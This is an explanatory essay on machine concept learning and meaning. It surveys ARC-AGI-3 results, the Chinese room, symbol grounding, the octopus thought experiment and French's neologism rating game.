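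In the game cd82, the player uses a container and paint to reproduce a target pattern shown in the top left corner. To win, the player has to turn the container the right way and then dip it in the paint. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains how two models failed at the game in the spring of 2026. By its sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out that one button turned the container and another applied paint, but it never connected these facts with the target. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand, or as Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colors. Both models scored under 1% across the private games used for official scores.

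The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needed:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number a typical person took to finish the level. Beating that person earns only a small bonus. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI would score 1%. In practice, the testers stop a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the person, so any level it finishes is worth at least 4%. The best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, so the models finished very few levels.

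Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

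A model that finished every level but needed 20% more actions than the person would score 69%, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that a model failed three games in ten. The claim that people "can solve 100%" of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the same change let GPT-5.6 Sol complete all six levels of cd82, when no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The weights were the same in both setups, so the model could work out the rules but had trouble remembering them.

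### A concept before a word

If a concept is what lets a learner sort new cases, draw inferences and act, then winning a single level of a game is weak evidence that the learner has gained a concept. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game, ka59, using the false rule that a click teleported its character. The game was about matching shapes and pushing them. The false rule happened to work on the first level, so the model kept using it and got stuck on the second.

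Finishing every level is much better evidence, because the later levels are new cases that expose a wrong rule. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra formed usable concepts of how these games work without being given words for them. It then made up its own labels. On level 8 of the game s5i5, its notes included "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", a shorthand for the level and the direction of a central part. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, welcomed this but pointed out that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

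Even a perfect score on these games wouldn't show that a machine had gained a new basic concept. The designers wanted people to be able to win without special knowledge, so they built every rule from ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. For example, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) states in one sentence the rule of the game ft09, where small patterned tiles show which of their neighbors must match a certain color and which must differ from it. Discovering that rule is harder than being told it, but a player can do so by combining familiar concepts.

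One successful program works much as Fodor described. It forms a hypothesis about a game's rules, tests it with a few actions, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. Frieder built the program, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), around an open language model. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition based on these games, and none of its weights were trained on the test games.

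Some of the rise in scores may also have come from practice or better vision. The ARC Prize Foundation warns that developers can train a model on large numbers of similar games. It had already caught Gemini 3 using the color codes from an earlier ARC test, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The private games differ a lot from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. When *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, people no longer solved them in fewer steps than the models. This suggests that part of the early gap came from trouble with vision and spatial reasoning, although the rewritten games weren't exact copies.

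### Drawing the line for people

An adult who wins cd82 already knows about containers, paint and turning things around, so winning is no better evidence that a person has gained a new basic concept than that GPT-6 Astra has. In all three lines of research, people and machines could succeed by recombining concepts they already had.

Carey's example of children learning number words remains the best candidate for gaining a new concept rather than a new name for an old one, but psychologists haven't settled whether it is one. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey (2011) replied to a large group of commentators on her book. Some doubted that children ever gain truly new concepts, while others thought they do so much more often than she had claimed. The evidence is hard to get because nobody can list everything a two-year-old can think before learning to count.

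Researchers could get closer with a machine, because they can control what it learns from. They could train a model on text and pictures with every number above four removed, and check that no instruction in its existing vocabulary got it to pick out sets of seven. They could then teach it the list of number words, with examples for only the first four, and test it on seven again. Success would be good evidence for Carey, provided that a second model taught a shuffled list still failed.

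Fodor could reply that the model must always have been able to represent seven, because it learned the concept. But he could say that about any learner and any result. The two sides would then agree about what the model could do before and after the lesson, and disagree only about whether a learner already has a concept it can't yet use.

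## Must a machine have sensed the world for its words to mean anything?

Fodor and Carey disagreed about where a learner's concepts come from, but both assumed that those concepts are about things in the world. That assumption is open to question for a language model. If a user defines a dax as a cup with two handles, the definition helps only if "cup" and "handle" already mean something to the model. A model trained only on text has processed those words alongside other words, but has never seen or held a cup.

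### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of a restaurant without paying, such a program could infer that he hadn't eaten it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle denied that these programs understood anything, and he thought the same of ELIZA and SHRDLU.

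Searle imagines being locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the people outside read his symbols as answers. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

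The argument has three premises:

1. A computer program works on symbols only by their shapes.
2. A person could follow any such program for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.

If all three are true, running the right program isn't enough to make a computer understand Chinese. Searle still considered the brain a machine that thinks, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might think too.

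The room can also handle a new word. Suppose someone passes in a Chinese sentence that defines a made-up word as a cup with two handles. The rules tell Searle to copy the sentence into a notebook and use it whenever the new shape turns up. He could then correctly answer a question about someone with a weak grip, reject near misses and accept corrections, without knowing that anyone was talking about cups. So even a perfect score on the tests for a taught word wouldn't satisfy Searle. But his objection isn't specific to new words, since he wouldn't understand the Chinese word for "cup" either.

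Searle's critics have never agreed on what is wrong with the argument. According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rules and the notebooks, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the notebooks and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer isn't decisive, because something inside the man might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replies that the part of the man that handles Chinese would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but that is the point the two sides dispute. Our intuitions may not help much either, because a rule book that could produce good answers to any question would be enormous, and it is hard to imagine what following it would involve.

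Another reply is that the computer could understand words if it were put in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle says the camera would only send more symbols to the man, who wouldn't know they came from a camera. By this standard, the agents that learned words by acting in a room understood no more than ELIZA did.

### A dictionary that leads only to more words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, but thought he could identify what was missing. He asks us to imagine learning Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition would lead us to more symbols we don't know, and we would never reach anything we understand.

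Learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese is very difficult for someone who already speaks another language, but it may be possible. People have deciphered ancient languages in much the same way, drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought nobody could learn Chinese this way as a first language, and that a program with nothing but symbols is in the same position.

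His argument starts from the same premise as Searle's, that such a program manipulates symbols only according to their shapes. People can interpret the symbols, but then the meaning comes from the people, as it does with the words in a book. Defining a symbol with other symbols doesn't solve the problem, because those symbols need meanings too. So at least some symbols must get their meaning from something that isn't a symbol.

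Harnad proposed that the senses supply it. A learner who sees horses stores copies of how they look, which help it to tell one horse from another. It also learns which features separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this part of the learning. Once the learner has connected "horse" and "stripes" to the world in this way, it can gain a new word from a definition:

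"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognize one at first sight. "Dax" would work in the same way:

"dax" = "cup" & "two handles"

So Harnad thought a learner could get a word's meaning from a definition alone, as long as the chain of definitions ends in words the learner has connected to the world in some other way. A child who knows cups and handles meets this condition. A vision-language model at least partly meets it, because it has learned to recognize cups in pictures. A model trained only on text doesn't, so the definition of "dax" would lead it only to more words, as in the Chinese dictionary.

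Harnad also disagrees with Searle about when a system's words have meanings of their own. He would accept that they do if the system could distinguish, identify and describe all the things they refer to. The man in Searle's robot could do all of that without understanding anything.

Harnad's argument was about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he didn't count neural networks among them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a network trained on text appears to have the same difficulty, except that it relates lists of numbers (vectors), rather than symbols, only to one another.

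### The octopus and the coconut catapult

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this kind of argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways in place of the other.

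The octopus might get away with this during small talk. But suppose the castaway invents a catapult for coconuts and sends instructions for building one. Bender and Koller thought the octopus wouldn't understand them, because it has never come across a coconut and doesn't know what the word refers to. The catapult tests the same thing as a dax, since it is something new that the speaker describes in familiar words.

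Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail with new things like the catapult. They also claimed that such a system can't learn meaning even in principle, because it receives only form. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate.

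The prediction has not held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that by 2023 language models often gave plausible replies to questions about things like coconut catapults. WinoDict is better evidence, because those replies could be based on what people have written about catapults. Nobody had written about "plest", but PaLM, which learned only from text, could still use its definition.

The success of today's leading models is weaker evidence here than it might seem. As Coelho Mollo and Millière have since noted, language models have become more multimodal (able to work with pictures or sound as well as text) and more often work inside systems that use tools. A correct explanation of a new device doesn't show what text alone can teach if the model has also learned from millions of pictures. Older and weaker models such as PaLM provide better evidence of that.

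A defender of the octopus argument could also reply that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model has been trained on an immense amount of text, including plenty about coconuts. This is true, but it changes the argument, because if more text would have helped the octopus, its problem was too little text rather than a lack of contact with the world.

None of this affects the claim about what is possible in principle. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that, on Bender and Koller's definition, a translation program that built a rich internal model of the world from language alone, and relies on it to interpret sentences, still doesn't use meaning. Their claim covers every model trained only on form, however well it performs, so no test score can refute it, and anyone who rejects it has to argue that the definition of meaning is wrong. Some researchers have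 cited Bender and Koller as if they had found a flaw in particular models that better training might fix.

One reason to doubt the definition is that meaning seems to involve more than reference. "The chipped dax" and "the dax Ana bought in May" might refer to the same cup, but they don't mean the same thing. This distinction goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege, and *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the verdict on the octopus depends on it. If meaning is only reference, a text-trained model's internal states are meaningless unless they refer to the world indirectly, but if meaning includes more, the model may have some of it.

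### Finding the world in the pattern of words

Another way to answer the octopus argument is to show that the patterns in text match patterns in the world. Words for similar things tend to appear in similar sentences, so a model gives "cup" and "mug" similar vectors. A network trained only on pictures also gives cups and mugs similar vectors, because they look alike. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys evidence that a simple rule can convert one set of vectors into the other:

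y ≈ W × x

Here x is the text model's vector for a word, y is the vision model's vector for the thing the word names, and W is a grid of numbers, the same for every word. If the rule works for many words, the two networks must have arranged their vectors in similar ways, even though the text model received no pictures and the vision model no sentences.

Frozen, the early system that learned names from pictures, used a language model trained on text. The model could caption pictures without any change to its weights, so it was already organized in a way that pictures could fit into. However, Frozen's vision encoder had learned from pictures that people had captioned, so people supplied the connection between the words and the things.

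Matching patterns may also fail to settle what words refer to. The words "north", "east", "south" and "west" each have one opposite and two neighbors, and they follow a fixed order around the compass. If "north" meant east, "east" meant south and so on, all of those relations would still hold. A sentence such as "The sun rises in the east" narrows the possibilities, but only for someone who knows what "sun" refers to. The more words a learner has, the fewer ways there are to reassign them all while preserving the relations between them. Even if only one possible assignment were left, a philosopher could ask why a matching pattern should count as reference. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines whether such matches can give a text-only model internal states that represent things outside language.

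### Meaning as a word's role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argued that a language model's words can have meaning without referring to anything. On their view, much of a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other words and concepts and which inferences it allows. Someone who knows the meaning of "larger" can infer that if a dax is larger than a thimble, the thimble is smaller than the dax. Words such as "and" and "unicorn" have meanings even though neither refers to anything in the world.

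On this view, the tests for a taught word measure meaning fairly directly. If a model learns that a dax is a cup with two handles, and then works out who would find one useful and whether a sugar bowl is one, it has given the word a role, even if it has never seen a cup.

But for many words, role doesn't seem to be enough. Some of the children Carey and Bartlett taught knew that "chromium" was a color without knowing which one. Suppose such a child also learned that chromium is a kind of green, that it is darker than lime and that people use it for army jackets. She could draw many correct inferences and still hand over the wrong tray when asked for the chromium one. She would know part of what the word means, but not which color it names. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that relations between words can't explain how any word connects to the world.

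### Reference borrowed from other speakers

People refer to many things they have never seen. A schoolchild can talk about Napoleon because she heard the name from a teacher, who read it in a book, and so on back to people who met him. She might know almost nothing about him, or be wrong about most of what she believes, and still be talking about Napoleon.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen (2024) apply this to language models. As Rhee (2026) summarizes their argument in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, people have used the words in a model's training text to refer to things, so the text is more than strings of letters. If a word's reference depends on its history in a community and not on what each speaker has experienced, a model could inherit that reference from the people who wrote the text. Rhee also describes a more detailed version by Koch,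 who argues that models can refer with proper names in this way.

The made-up word "dax" has no such history, or at least none that fits the user's definition, but the user starts one by defining it. When the model answers a question about daxes, it uses the word as the user introduced it, much as the schoolchild uses "Napoleon" as her teacher did. A word that machines invent for each other, such as "dakilo" in the naming game, is a harder case because they have no human speaker to inherit it from. If "dakilo" refers to a creature, it must be because the agents stored a link between the word and the picture.

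This view may set too low a bar for reference. ELIZA also got the word "dax" from its user when it replied "Your dax is broken", and nobody thinks it understood. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose theory of names Koch builds on, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. ELIZA plainly had no such intention, but whether a language model does is almost as controversial as whether it understands. If no such intention is required, a model's word "dax" could refer to daxes even if the model could do nothing with the word, so inherited reference would be little evidence that the model had learned it.

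### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make a model's internal states, and not just its words, be about the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: a word's links to the world (referential grounding), to images and movements inside the system, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, and to a store of facts. They argue that only referential grounding would make the internal states be about the world.

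They therefore criticize Harnad's solution. Connecting the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse links one internal state to another, but doesn't explain what makes the image about horses. The image may resemble a horse, but it also resembles a mule, a toy horse and other pictures of horses.

Rhee explains that their own answer has two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the job of carrying that information. The heart is the usual example of how selection can give something a job. It pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its job is to pump, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping.

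Training also selects among a model's internal states. Suppose one of these states reliably differs between cities in France and cities elsewhere. The state carries information about the world indirectly, through people who knew where the cities were and wrote about them. If training preserved the state because it helped the model give correct answers about cities, the state meets both conditions.

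Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is especially good for models further trained on people's ratings of their answers. A model that only learns to predict text does well by matching what people write, whether or not it is true. Raters can reward a model for being right about the world, but they can also reward answers for being pleasant, confident or complete. If they mostly reward those other qualities, it is less clear that a state's function is to track where cities are rather than what raters like.

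If this account is right, a machine doesn't need a body, or even a camera, for its internal states to be about the world. Having one isn't enough either, because a system could connect words to pictures without meeting both conditions. Sight and movement could still make learning faster, and they may teach a machine things that nobody writes down.

A word defined in conversation, such as "dax", complicates this view because training never selected anything for it. A supporter could reply that training may have selected a general ability to use definitions, and that the model's internal state for "dax" would get its job from that ability. Similarly, when a chameleon turns a shade no chameleon has turned before, the new color still has the job of hiding the animal, because natural selection preserved the mechanism that produces such colors.

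Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are arguing only that language models' internal states can be about the world, not that the models understand anything. Even this claim is controversial. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters here but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

### A profile instead of a single link

Rhee, a physicist, accepts much of this but thinks that philosophers have too simple a picture of reference. Rhee argues that a word refers through a profile of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and habits of correction, while philosophers often talk as if there were a single link between a word and a thing. "Paris" can refer to a city in France or one in Texas, and a speaker uses the rest of the conversation to work out which.

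Rhee's argument starts from the fact that we can't inspect the mental image another person has when they say "Paris". We decide they mean the city because they can answer questions about it, tell it apart from other places, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. A language model lacks human perceptions and personal memories, but it has learned from text that reflects them. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, which depends on human reference and works differently inside the machine.

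The profile of a newly taught word would be very thin at first, containing only "a cup with two handles" and whatever that implies. It grows when Ana tells the model that a sugar bowl isn't a dax because a dax is for drinking from. This gradual growth fits how people learn words better than a single link does, since children often know some parts of a word's meaning before others.

As evidence, Rhee cites research that found features inside models corresponding to particular people, places or facts. This evidence is indirect, as Rhee says. Such features show that a model stores information about Paris in an organized way, but someone who thinks the model stores only patterns of words would also expect this. The theory's main contribution is to explain what inherited reference would have to look like inside a model for the model to use it.

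### "Flugblogs" for breakfast

Most of these arguments don't depend on how well a machine performs, but the cognitive scientist Robert French (1990) made a testable claim in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. He argued that a machine could not pass for a person in a long typed conversation unless it had experienced the world as people do, and he used made-up words to show why.

In French's Neologism Rating Game, an examiner asks people to rate made-up names from 0 (completely implausible) to 10 (completely plausible). How good is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or of air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water? How good is "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star? The examiner collects people's ratings for 50 to 100 such questions, averages them for each question, and then puts the same questions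 to a person and a machine. French expected the person's answers to be closer to the averages than the machine's.

People can answer these questions although they have never seen the words before. According to French, this is because a new word faintly activates many familiar ones. "Flugblogs" brings to mind "flub", "thug", "ugly", "blob" and "bog", which are unappealing associations for a breakfast cereal. "Flugly" also contains "ugly", but it resembles "snugly" and "cuddly", and the Ugly Duckling makes even "ugly" seem rather sweet for a teddy bear. Nobody could program all these associations by hand, and French thought that a machine could acquire them only by living a life like ours, with experiences such as falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries.

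The associations also change with the culture. French wrote this in 1990, before "blog" was a word, so "Flugblogs" might now seem a more plausible name for a computer company than it did then.

French thought a machine could fail the test and still be intelligent. He compared the test to one devised by islanders who know of no flying animal except the seagull and certify that something flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. A helicopter would fail their test even though it flies. He suggested that abilities such as learning new concepts and adapting old ones might be a better measure of intelligence in general.

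### Counting web pages

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to show that a machine without a body could give humanlike answers by counting words on web pages. The program used a search engine that covered about 350 million pages in English. The program had already answered 74% of synonym questions correctly from a test of English for foreign students, compared with an average of 64.5% for applicants to American colleges.

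To rate a name for an actress, the program estimated how often similar names appeared near the word "actress":

score = pages with a similar name near "actress" / pages with "actress"

Since "Flugly" was too rare to search for, Turney counted any capitalized word that began with "Flu" and came within ten words of "actress". The page also had to contain another word from the question, such as "glamorous". The program then rescaled the scores to run from 1 to 10. Turney fixed the method in advance and allowed only one attempt at each question.

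| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | All pages searched | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| An accountant in a comedy film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

French had put the three names in the same order. But the ratings rested on less evidence than they appear to. If just two more pages had mentioned an actress near a "Flu" word, the actress would have scored higher than the accountant. "Fluffy" also begins with "Flu", which probably explains much of the teddy bear's high rating. And because the lowest score always became 1 and the highest always became 10, even a bad name would have received a 10 for some use.

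In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) replied mostly by trying the program on other questions. They asked it to rate first names for a father and for a mother. It chose "John" as the best name for both, and its two sets of ratings were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). The program only counted which words appeared together, and pages that mention fathers tend to mention mothers too. It also rated lawyers as more like kangaroos than "slimeballs", while 26 American students put slimeballs near the top.

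French and Labiouse also noticed that the program would rate "Fluviana" exactly the same as "Flugly", because it used only the first three letters. But "Natalya Fluviana" could easily be a film star's name, and much of what puts people off "Flugly" is in the letters the program didn't use.

These are good objections to Turney's program, but they don't show that a machine needs a body. The web contains plenty of evidence that mothers are women, and the program missed it because its method was crude. Any current language model can identify John as an unusual name for a mother, though French and Labiouse attributed the program's failure to do so partly to a lack of experience of the world.

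Some questions depend more directly on having a body. French and Labiouse mention questions that people can answer only by trying something out, because the answer depends on the lengths of their fingers or the position of their eyes. A machine trained on text could answer such a question only if someone had tried it and written about it, or if the machine could work out the result from what people have written about hands and eyes.

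### Playing the rating game today

"Flugly" is unattractive partly because of its sound. People tend to associate certain sounds with certain qualities, even in words they have never heard, a tendency psychologists call sound symbolism. A language model starts at a disadvantage because it receives tokens rather than sounds. But spelling preserves a lot of information about sound, and a model's training text includes poems, puns and complaints about ugly names.

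Recent models can respond to what a made-up word looks like. GPT-5.4, for example, identified which invented adjectives resembled "asleep", but that test was about grammar, not whether a name sounds cute.

There is also evidence that a model's associations can differ from ours. Gemma, for example, gave "lack" as a synonym for its new word for one-sentence answers. French's examiner could use such words by asking how well "a lack answer" describes a short reply.

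A fair version of the game would need new names and different scoring. People have discussed "Flugly" and "Flugblogs" in print for decades, so a current model may have been trained on French's own explanation of why "Flugly" suits a teddy bear and "Flugblogs" doesn't suit a cereal. French expected the person's ratings to be closer to the average than the machine's, but individual people have their own tastes, and a model trained on text from millions of people might be good at predicting the average. If people's ratings of a name average 5 and most individuals are about two points away from that, a model that always answered 5 would score as more human than nearly all of them. A better test would check whether the model's ratings fall among those of individual people and vary about as much.

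French and Labiouse also answered that the examiner could test the questions on the best available program beforehand and remove every question it answered as people do. A machine would then pass only if no questions were left that could expose it. This is a reasonable way to detect a machine, but it makes the original claim much harder to refute, because a single odd answer would be enough to defend the claim.

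If a model trained only on text matched people's ratings of new names, French would be wrong about how a machine could acquire these associations. The model's words still might not refer to anything, since Searle's man could produce the same ratings by following rules. If the model failed, it might be because it had never heard speech rather than because it had never tasted a strawberry.

### Does understanding require conscious experience?

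Some philosophers think that a machine could have everything discussed so far and still not understand, because it would have no conscious experience of knowing what a dax is. In 1980, Searle wrote mainly about intentionality, the way thoughts are about things, and held that it depends on the causal powers of the brain. In later versions of the argument, he focused on consciousness. He argued that a computer model of consciousness doesn't produce consciousness, just as a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anybody wet.

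Harnad acknowledged that connecting a system's words to the world would not guarantee that they meant anything to it subjectively. But he thought that if a system could do everything people can do with words and things, that would be as close to a guarantee as we could ever hope to get.

Others deny that understanding requires experience. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) describes an argument by the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who follows Daniel Dennett's criticism of Searle. Søgaard argues that consciousness can't be necessary for understanding language, because people can understand it unconsciously. In the word-association experiments that French relied on, for example, people recognize "butter" as a word more quickly after reading "bread", without trying to connect the two. But those people could also understand the words consciously. The experiments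 show that part of understanding happens outside awareness, but not that a being with no experience at all could understand.

Havlík goes further and argues that language models understand language rather than simulate understanding. Part of the argument is that neural networks on ordinary computers can now recognize faces and use language, abilities Searle thought depended on biology. This counts against some of what Searle said about brains, but it doesn't refute the Chinese room argument, because Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect.

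For the same reason, tests of word learning can't settle the dispute. Bayes' rule makes it clear what a test would have to do:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | conscious) / P(pass | not conscious)

Suppose a machine learns the word "dax", applies it to new cases, accepts a correction and remembers it a week later. Searle thinks a machine without consciousness could do all of this, so he would consider conscious and unconscious machines about equally likely to pass, and the result would not change his odds that this machine is conscious. Someone who thought a conscious machine had a 90% chance of passing, and an unconscious one only 10%, should multiply those odds by nine. How much the result should change a person's view therefore depends on what they already believe experience contributes to learning a word.

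We can't find out which of them is right by running more word-learning tests, because we would first need some machines that we knew were conscious and others that we knew were not. Psychologists can compare words that a person noticed with words that flashed by too quickly to notice, because they can rely on the person to report which were which. A language model can write that it knows what a dax is and can picture one clearly, but it learned to write from people describing their own experience, so we can't rely on its report in the same way.
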